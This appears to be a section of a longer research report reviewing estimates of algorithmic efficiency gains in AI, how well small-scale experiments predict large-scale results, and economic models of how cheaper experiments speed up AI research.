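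The rate of improvement can vary a lot even within one field. Software for a type of planning problem called mixed-integer programming doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, according to a benchmark designed by the head of a company that sells such software. Koch and colleagues found a gain of only about 50-fold between roughly 2001 and 2020, or a doubling every three and a half years. Sherry and Thompson reviewed more than 100 families of algorithms and found that about half had improved little or not at all. Estimates from AI come from well-funded tasks on which progress is undisputed, so they are probably a poor guide to problems on which researchers are stuck.

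### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, which Cotra relied on, came from retraining 15 popular image-recognition networks and counting the operations each took to match AlexNet. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. Chips improving at the traditional Moore's law rate would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period.

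The 44-fold figure depends on some small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast the newer networks learn, which often made them look two to four times more efficient.

Algorithms improved faster on other tasks. Thanks to the transformer, the compute needed to match a 2014 translation system fell 61-fold in three years, a halving time of six months. The program AlphaZero matched its year-old predecessor at Go with an eighth of the compute, though this was one team improving its own system.

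*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that Hernandez and Brown's estimated rate of algorithmic progress could change by about a factor of ten depending on the performance level chosen. If the level is easy to reach, old designs soon get to it with extra compute alone, so better methods seem to matter little. An old design might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard level, which makes better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

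Erdil and Besiroglu avoided relying on one level of performance by fitting an equation to the published results of 124 image-recognition models. They estimated that the compute needed halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That is a 2.5-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.4-fold to eightfold.

They also estimated how much of the improvement in accuracy came from methods, compute and data. They took an old system and a new one, and used their equation to replace the old system's methods, compute and data with the new one's, one at a time. The contribution assigned to each change depends on the order, so they averaged over all possible orders, which gives what economists call Shapley values. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a network from 2015, better methods accounted for 65% of the improvement and compute for 35%. For a later and much larger model, methods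 and compute accounted for about 44% each and extra data for the remaining 12%.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied a similar approach to 231 language models. They measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text, on collections such as Wikipedia articles. Their preferred equation was

loss = A / (effective size)^α + B / (effective data)^β

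where A, B, α and β are constants. A model's effective size is its number of parameters multiplied by a factor that grows each year as methods improve, and effective data works the same way. Because training compute is roughly proportional to size times data, the halving times combine as 1/T = 1/T_size + 1/T_data. If better methods halved the size needed every 24 months and the data needed every 12, for example, the compute needed would halve every 8.

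The compute needed halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval for the preferred equation to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that true progress could be as much as nine times slower, because the equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time.

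At the measured rate, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. Nobody has observed a gain that large, because nobody has trained a 2014 design with nearly enough compute to make the comparison. The figure may also apply only to very large models, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured only a 7.9-fold gain at a small scale.

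Over the same nine years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate that 60% to 95% of the improvement in prediction came from scaling up models and data, and 5% to 40% from better methods. This favours the view that progress has needed a lot of compute. But a single discovery could still help a lot. They estimated that the transformer gave the same gain as about seven times more compute, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

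#### Separating methods from compute

Such studies are difficult mainly because newer language models are usually also bigger. Suppose a 2022 model is much better than a 2019 model and used 1,000 times as much compute. The extra compute might explain the whole improvement if performance rises steeply with compute, but if it rises slowly, better methods must explain most of it. The best evidence would be a 2019 design trained with 2022 amounts of compute, but hardly anyone spends that much money on an old design.

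In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability. They assumed that capability = k × ln(compute) + b, where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share methods and data. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. These estimates imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

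This is a cleverer way to separate the two causes, but each family contains only four models. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of fourfold a year, and using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20-fold. With confidence intervals, the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold. The researchers also estimated the gain from the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, and got ninefold.

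### Estimates that include newer models

In February 2026 Epoch AI published a review of this research by Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study. The uncertainty ranges he collected for pre-training, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some trend lines fitted to only a few models gave absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200-million-fold a year.

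Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. He thinks his estimate is higher than the 2024 one partly because that study left out post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem before answering. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* concluded that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks, with a gain of roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests. But companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to measure a trend.

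#### Catching up with earlier models

Some of the highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of performance falls after somebody first reaches it. This can be faster than the rate at which better methods improve the most capable models, because later developers know that the level is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one.

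*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks and drew a line for each score level. The median line showed a 16-fold gain a year, and a weighted average showed 57-fold. Individual lines ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. A commenter thought that results this scattered showed the method was unreliable, and that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused the high numbers. When the analysis was rerun without them, the median was still 16-fold and the weighted average was 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim about those models.

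The commenter's other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on these benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. The author's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The author and the commenter agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

#### The cost of running a model

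Other researchers have measured how fast the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running models on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens (pieces of text) each model used by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year for the models that offered the best value.

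Only part of the fall in price comes from better methods, since chips also got cheaper and companies cut their profit margins. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year from better methods. The price fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it fell 31-fold a year in the top group and 1.7-fold in the bottom group.

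#### Comparing the estimates

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) averages four estimates to get a single rate for an economic model. It gives half the weight to an estimate based on the cost of running models and a sixth each to the 2024 language-model study, the nine-month halving time in image recognition, and an estimate of the scale-independent gains in language models. That last estimate is about 1.1-fold a year, far below the others. The weighted average is 2.5-fold a year. Giving half the weight to the lowest estimate instead would lower it to about 1.7-fold.

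| Study | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training, image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training, combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
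| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running language models, 2024–2025 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The rows are not independent, because several studies use the same models and Epoch AI's data. Some of the ranges are statistical confidence intervals, while those for MIRI and Epoch AI are personal judgements.

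The differences matter a good deal for the cheap path. In the search-rate example, a costly test cost 10,000 times as much as a cheap one. If chip prices stayed the same and the gains applied equally at every scale, the costly test would become as cheap as today's cheap one in ten years if the compute needed fell 2.5-fold a year, or in four years if it fell tenfold a year. Epoch AI's 80% range implies between about two and a half and 13 years.

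### Better data or better algorithms

Epoch AI's review suggests that better data produced much of the efficiency gain that these studies attribute to algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts that their designs differ enough to explain a gain that large.

Developers now filter their data carefully, pay experts to write more, and use large models to produce training material for small ones. This last method is called distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an ability that a larger model already has.

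In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) thinks that, apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier.

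| Possible source of nanochat's 600-fold saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Better data | 8-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold |
| Software that makes better use of the chips | 2.5-fold |

Excluding the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or a little under twofold a year. The learning algorithms alone account for about 26% a year. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model and did not check the breakdown in detail, so the breakdown shows only that his account could fit the total.

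Byrnes cares about the breakdown because it might indicate how much compute the first brain-like AGI will need. If researchers usually get close to the most efficient version of a method soon after discovering it, that AGI might need little compute almost from the start. If efficiency takes thousands of person-years of small improvements, the first version could need a giant cluster, as the commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expected. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours early efficiency, but he calls the analogy between them and brain-like AGI weak evidence. The 44-fold gain in image recognition fits his view less well, because Hernandez and Brown trained all their networks on the same pictures, so better data can't explain it.

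### Old abilities and new ones

These studies can measure falling costs only after some system has reached a given level of performance, and that first system may have been extremely expensive. A falling cost for old abilities therefore doesn't show that researchers discovered new ones cheaply. The cost of the most capable systems has been rising. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks was rising between threefold and 18-fold a year. On the graduate-level science test, about half of the improvement was associated with spending more on each answer.

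The studies also mostly count final training runs and leave out the compute used to find the design. EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold saving on AlexNet, came partly from an automated search over designs. Hernandez and Brown say they measured only the compute for training the finished model, so their figure excludes that search. A trend in training compute therefore cannot show whether the experiments behind it needed little compute.

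In another way, the method probably understates progress, because it misses the breakthroughs that make an ability possible at all. Hernandez and Brown estimate that DQN, a 2013 game-playing program, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to reach the same level at Go. Nobody would pay to test this, so the saving doesn't appear in the data. Such breakthroughs could come from experiments that use little compute or from ones that use a lot.

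IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, running on a supercomputer. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* describes later tests by the researcher Hippke, who found that modern algorithms could have reached Deep Blue's level with the computing power of a 1994 desktop PC. Hardware that many people could afford was therefore sufficient three years before the match, but nobody had yet discovered the algorithms needed.

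## Experiments on whether small-scale findings hold at large scale

Cheap experiments help only if the methods that work best in small tests also work best in large models, and if small tests can reveal the methods that matter most. If both conditions hold, a university can discover most of what a frontier lab can, and running more tests is an advantage. If not, a cheap test in the search-rate model has a lower chance of success than it appears to, and some discoveries are open only to people who can afford large models.

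This decides much of the dispute over language models, though not over Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, which researchers could test at full size.

### Two curves with different slopes

Researchers usually describe how a method improves with compute by an equation called a scaling law:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α depend on the method. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the loss above E falls in a straight line as compute grows, and α is the steepness of the line. A method that lowers A shifts the whole line down and gives the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale. A scale-dependent innovation raises α, which makes the line steeper, so its gain grows with compute.

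Suppose an old method has an α of 0.067 and a new one has an α of 0.093, but at 10¹⁸ FLOP the new method's loss above E is 5% higher.

| Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.5-fold |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁰ | 3-fold |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.7 × 10²³ | 17-fold |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 100-fold |

The gain is proportional to C raised to the power of (new α / old α) − 1, which is 0.39 here, so each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about six. At the October 2026 price, the smallest test costs about $2, and someone who ran only that test would conclude that the new method wastes half its compute. A company that spent $2 million on the largest test would find that the same method is worth a hundredfold increase in compute.

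### Removing methods one at a time

The two slopes in this example come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which a group led by Hans Gundlach at MIT tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach's group started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, adjusted the learning rate (how much the network changes at each step of training), and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

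| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale signals | LayerNorm | 1.09-fold |
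| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

The group also compared the transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching designs, gives a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but the measured difference between the LSTM and the modern transformer was 7.9-fold. Removing one part at a time seems to exaggerate each part's value because the other parts no longer fit, just as, in the group's analogy, a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

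Adding published estimates for three improvements the group did not test (better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and the mixture-of-experts design) raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 1/290 of 22,000.

#### Where the missing gain went

Researchers trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each design. The exponent α, which sets the slope of the scaling curve, was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to transformers therefore changed the slope much more than later changes to the transformer did. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017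 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make models bigger. In 2022 Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. According to a formula that Gundlach's group derived, following the newer advice improves compute efficiency about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that the group took as typical of 2023, and about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP.

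At that 2023 level, the group attributes a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold to rebalancing data and model size, and 2.6-fold to everything else. Multiplied together, these make about 3,360-fold. The first two account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add. The 22,000 figure is still 6.5 times larger, and the group suggests that better data and untested methods might explain the difference.

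On this account, what looks like a steady yearly rate of algorithmic progress comes partly from growth in compute. If a developer uses the same transformer design each year with more compute, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even though nobody has discovered anything new and the design gains no advantage over last year's transformer. If nobody had been able to train beyond 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total algorithmic gain over the decade might have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have given over the same period.

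### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 3,360-fold figure depends heavily on the difference in slope. If that difference were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and almost no time on LSTMs, so better tuning might make the LSTM curve steeper. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the study extends its curves across about five orders of magnitude, and that a difference in slope at small scales might not last at large ones.

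The total could also be too low. A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token. Gundlach's group assumed that this gives a twofold gain at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later work that estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP in one case and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP in another. In both cases, the gain grew with compute.

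This study is awkward to use as an argument against cheap experiments, because its own final experiments took three days on eight V100s, data-centre chips that NVIDIA introduced in 2017. The 3,360-fold estimate is reliable only if small runs can predict large ones, and in that case anyone with eight such chips could have seen that the transformer's curve was steeper.

A different set of small experiments suggests a larger role for data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the public model design of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public dataset of each year, and trained the combinations with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On a set of fairly easy tests, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain and the newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. But they warn that small runs may understate the gains from model design and overstate those from data. Many design changes prevent breakdowns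 that happen only in long runs on many chips, so small tests don't show their benefit. Careful filtering of data may help small models most, because they have little room for useless text. One paper that Forethought cites found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations

If some methods produce large gains only in large models, researchers would benefit from knowing in advance which ones. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an innovation compute-independent if its gain over its predecessor is similar with little compute and with a lot. An innovation is compute-dependent if it helps little, or does harm, with little compute but helps a great deal with more.

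The researchers used published results to estimate gains, then tested five of the methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Method | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
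| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | Independent | Not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention compares each word with only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention saves memory when people use the model. FlashAttention does the standard attention calculation in an order that makes better use of the chip's memory.

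Henry Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, wrote in the Epoch AI guest post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. He attributed perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent methods. He thought this dependence on compute would make it harder for AI systems to improve themselves rapidly through better software alone.

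The tests support this only weakly. The two compute-dependent methods improved from harmful to roughly neutral, but the experiments never reached a scale where either clearly helped. The larger model's results are also hard to interpret, because both methods ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which by the study's own definition should have meant a gain above one. The gain from the three "independent" methods fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold when the model roughly doubled in size, so they were not very independent of scale.

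Critics made the more basic objection that Josephson had confused the scale at which a method helps most with the scale at which people can discover it. The inventors of the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention demonstrated them in small experiments. Sanderson and colleagues took their own estimate of a 20- to 50-fold advantage for the transformer from its original 2017 results. The transformer, the most important compute-dependent innovation, therefore already had a large measurable advantage in a run that would now cost less than $50.

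Multi-query attention is a poor example for another reason. It is meant to make models cheaper to run, not to lower their loss during training. In its original 2019 tests, it made the decoder, the part of the model that writes text, about 12 times faster. An engineer could have worked out on paper that saving memory would matter more in larger models.

Tom Davidson had raised a related objection, that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress had not slowed even though few groups could run the largest ones. Josephson replied that what leading labs call a small experiment now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Experiments of that size may reveal compute-dependent effects without a full-scale run, but they cost far more than most independent researchers can afford. The claim that research needs experiments of this size is weaker and more plausible than the claim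 that it needs enormous models.

### What known innovations cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations found in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute for every model that the original paper described training. The total for the transformer paper was 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only about twice the compute of its final training run.

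Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount of compute. Most of these produce mathematically identical results faster, so checking them doesn't require training a whole model. But they can still require many chips at once. The inventors of one scheme for splitting a model across chips used hardware about as powerful as 480 H100s.

The other 27 ranged from 2 × 10¹⁸ to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. In the search-rate example, a cheap test cost $10,000, which buys about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP at the October 2026 price. Fourteen of the 27 used less compute than that. The most expensive, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, would cost about $740,000, far less than the $100 million for a costly test.

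Barnett also asked what would have happened if governments had limited compute. Either a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations. He concluded that such caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His figures leave out failed experiments and any later work to check that a method still helps in bigger models. For example, the experiments in the original paper on a technique for teaching models to fill in missing text used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek used another 8.6 × 10²² to check the technique for its own models. The catalogue also covers only what open developers chose to describe. Companies that keep their best methods secret may have discovered them with much larger experiments.

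Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued, the typical figure in 2028 would be 10²⁴ FLOP. The growth might mean that researchers have already found the methods that small tests can reveal and now need larger tests, or only that they had more chips and used them. Barnett found that experiments used more compute where researchers had more hardware, which fits either explanation.

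Larger experiments make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. Forethought gives the example of a world where nobody had invented the transformer. By 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so easily that people would almost certainly notice.

### A contest to train a small model quickly

Keller Jordan, a programmer, runs a public competition called *modded-nanogpt* that comes close to an ideal case of cheap experiments. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100s. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2. The first entry took 45 minutes in May 2024. Contributors had cut this to three minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

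In May 2026, three Yale students working on a class project cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026). The next month, the company Recursive used AI to reach 77.3 seconds (Wang, 2026). That is 35 times faster than the first entry, and a run of that length costs about 50 cents at the October 2026 rental price.

In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach checked how well the winning tricks worked in bigger models. The gains looked similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the small model. In a second contest that started from a 350-million-parameter model, most of the improvement came from transferring the small model's tricks more or less in one step. But Jordan said some of the tricks were unlikely to scale. Some may be what Gundlach calls scale-specific, such as a learning-rate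 adjustment that works only for models of one size.

None of the tricks showed the strong scale-dependence that the transformer did. Gundlach counts the contest's progress from 2019 because it began with a design close to the original GPT-2. This gives a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with the data held constant, close to what his group's earlier work implied for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. The contest is good evidence that small experiments can find many modest improvements that carry over to models about ten times larger. It is weaker evidence about models thousands of times larger, and its rules exclude methods that help only at that scale.

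One of its discoveries, Muon, has since been used at much larger scale. Muon is a new rule for updating a network's parameters, and in October 2024 it helped cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Millidge (2025) wrote in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that by August 2025 Muon was starting to displace AdamW, the standard rule. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a version of Muon that year to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Moonshot had to add a correction because some values inside the network grew dangerously large during training, a problem the small test had not revealed.

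A similar problem arose in nanochat, the project that matched GPT-2 for $73. Many of its improvements came from Jordan's contest. Its batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update, was chosen on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model needed a larger one. The project's documentation on Mintlify describes the fix, a formula that sets the batch size according to the number of layers.

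Tests that use so little compute also suit automated search. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, let AI agents work on the contest by themselves for about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed to see new human records to keep improving.

### Extrapolating from a series of small runs

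Researchers can train models with a new method and the old one at several small sizes, fit a scaling law to each method's results, and compare the slopes. A method with a steeper slope may be worth testing further even if it performs worse at every small size.

In the earlier example, the new method's loss above E would fall about 11% relative to the old one's for each hundredfold increase in compute. Careful researchers can measure a difference that large. To measure the slope instead of a single point, they can add runs at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP to one at 10¹⁹, which raises total compute by only 11%.

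In the best-known success of this approach, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. This is strong evidence that one design can improve predictably over a wide range of compute, but weaker evidence that researchers can rank new designs from small experiments, because OpenAI already knew how to tune the design it was using.

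The best-known failure is Kaplan's 2020 advice on model size and data, which was also extrapolated from small runs. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models and to details such as not counting some parameters. Correcting it did not require a run at the largest scale, since the Chinchilla experiments that did so took about 10²³ FLOP by Barnett's estimate, a third of the compute used to train GPT-3.

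A practical compromise is to test in stages. Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas. It could test all of them at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best 100 at 10²¹ and the best ten at 10²³. At the October 2026 price, this would cost about $2.1 million, compared with $190 million to test every idea at 10²³ FLOP. Most of the money goes on the last ten tests, so a group with $20,000 could afford the first stage but could not find out which of its ideas still work at larger scales.

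The first cut is the weak point. The new method from the earlier example gives only a 1.2-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so it might not make the best 100, even though its gain would be more than 40-fold at 10²³ FLOP. Ranking the ideas by slope would help the method make the cut if the lab tuned each idea properly at each size, but nobody yet knows how to tune an unfamiliar method properly. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho quotes him to illustrate why labs still need large experiments.

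Some methods show almost no benefit in small runs. Reasoning training rewards a model when it solves a problem, so a model that never succeeds learns very little. Ho thinks that this kind of training, and training on human feedback, would plausibly have been a waste of time with models like GPT-2. Somebody could have thought of either method and programmed it in 2019, but a series of GPT-2-sized runs that all scored close to zero would have given them no trend to extrapolate.

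## Economic models of how far cheaper experiments speed up research

Even if small tests are reliable, making them cheaper speeds up research only as far as researchers can use more of them. Economists study this with a research production function, a formula that relates the pace of progress to the inputs to research. The models of AI research below have two main inputs, researchers' work and experiment compute (the compute that labs use to test ideas).

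### Two formulas for the pace of research

The simpler formula, called Cobb-Douglas, is

pace = c × E^a × L^(1 − a)

where E is experiment compute, L is researchers' work, c is a constant, and the exponent a, between 0 and 1, describes how much the pace depends on compute. If a is 0.43, for example, 1% more compute raises the pace by about 0.43%.

One way to estimate a is to ask researchers how much they would slow down with less compute. If they expect that a fifth of the compute would halve their pace, a is ln 2 / ln 5, or 0.43. If all experiments then became ten times cheaper, a lab could run ten times as many for the same money, and the formula implies that its pace would rise by a factor of 10^0.43, or about 2.7. A tenfold speed-up would require experiments to become more than 200 times cheaper.

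The exponents can also be estimated from budgets. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that if labs divide their money to get the most research for it, each input's exponent equals its share of research spending. Across the US economy, pay makes up about 70% of spending on research and development, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this to set the exponent for intellectual work at 0.7. That leaves 0.3 for everything else, so making everything else ten times cheaper would double the pace. AI labs spend a larger share on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If all the rest was compute, a would be 0.67, and making experiments ten times cheaper would raise the pace 4.6-fold.

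The other common formula allows the two inputs to be better or worse replacements for each other:

pace = c × (a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above one, researchers can largely make up for missing compute, perhaps by designing their experiments more carefully, and adding more of either input alone can raise the pace without limit. When σ is below one, whichever input is scarce becomes a bottleneck. If a lab adds compute without hiring more researchers, each addition helps less and the pace approaches a ceiling. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

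The table shows how many times faster research becomes when experiments get cheaper while the number of researchers stays the same. All three columns start from an exponent of 0.43. An elasticity of 0.71 is about what economists have measured for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and 2.58 is an estimate for AI labs.

| Fall in the cost of experiments | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
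|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 100-fold | 3.1 | 7.2 | 29 |
| 1,000-fold | 3.6 | 20 | 260 |
| Unlimited | 4.1 | No limit | No limit |

The elasticity makes at most a twofold difference for a tenfold saving, but a very large difference for a saving as big as the one Byrnes expects from a brain-like algorithm.

### Why the gain can be smaller

These figures assume that labs use the savings to run more experiments. A lab that runs 1,000 experiments a year at $100,000 each could run 10,000 if the cost fell tenfold. If it instead makes each experiment ten times larger, it still runs 1,000 and gains only what it learns from the larger size. Labs have good reasons to run larger experiments, since some methods show their value only in large models. Final training runs are also growing, so an experiment at 1% of the final run's size may cost as much as before.

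The gain is also smaller if only some experiments get cheaper. Suppose a lab spends half its budget on small tests and half on large ones, and needs the two in fixed proportion. If only the small tests become ten times cheaper, the same budget buys just 1.8 times as many of each, and the pace of research rises by about 30%.

Even a real speed-up fades if improvements get harder to find. Models of AI research usually include this effect with an equation such as

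growth in A = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

where A is the efficiency of the best algorithms and research effort combines people and experiments. If φ is below one, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. If λ is below one, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The ratio λ / (1 − φ), called the return to research, gives the lasting effect. If it is one, doubling research effort for good eventually makes algorithms twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Cunningham and colleagues put it at roughly one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year.

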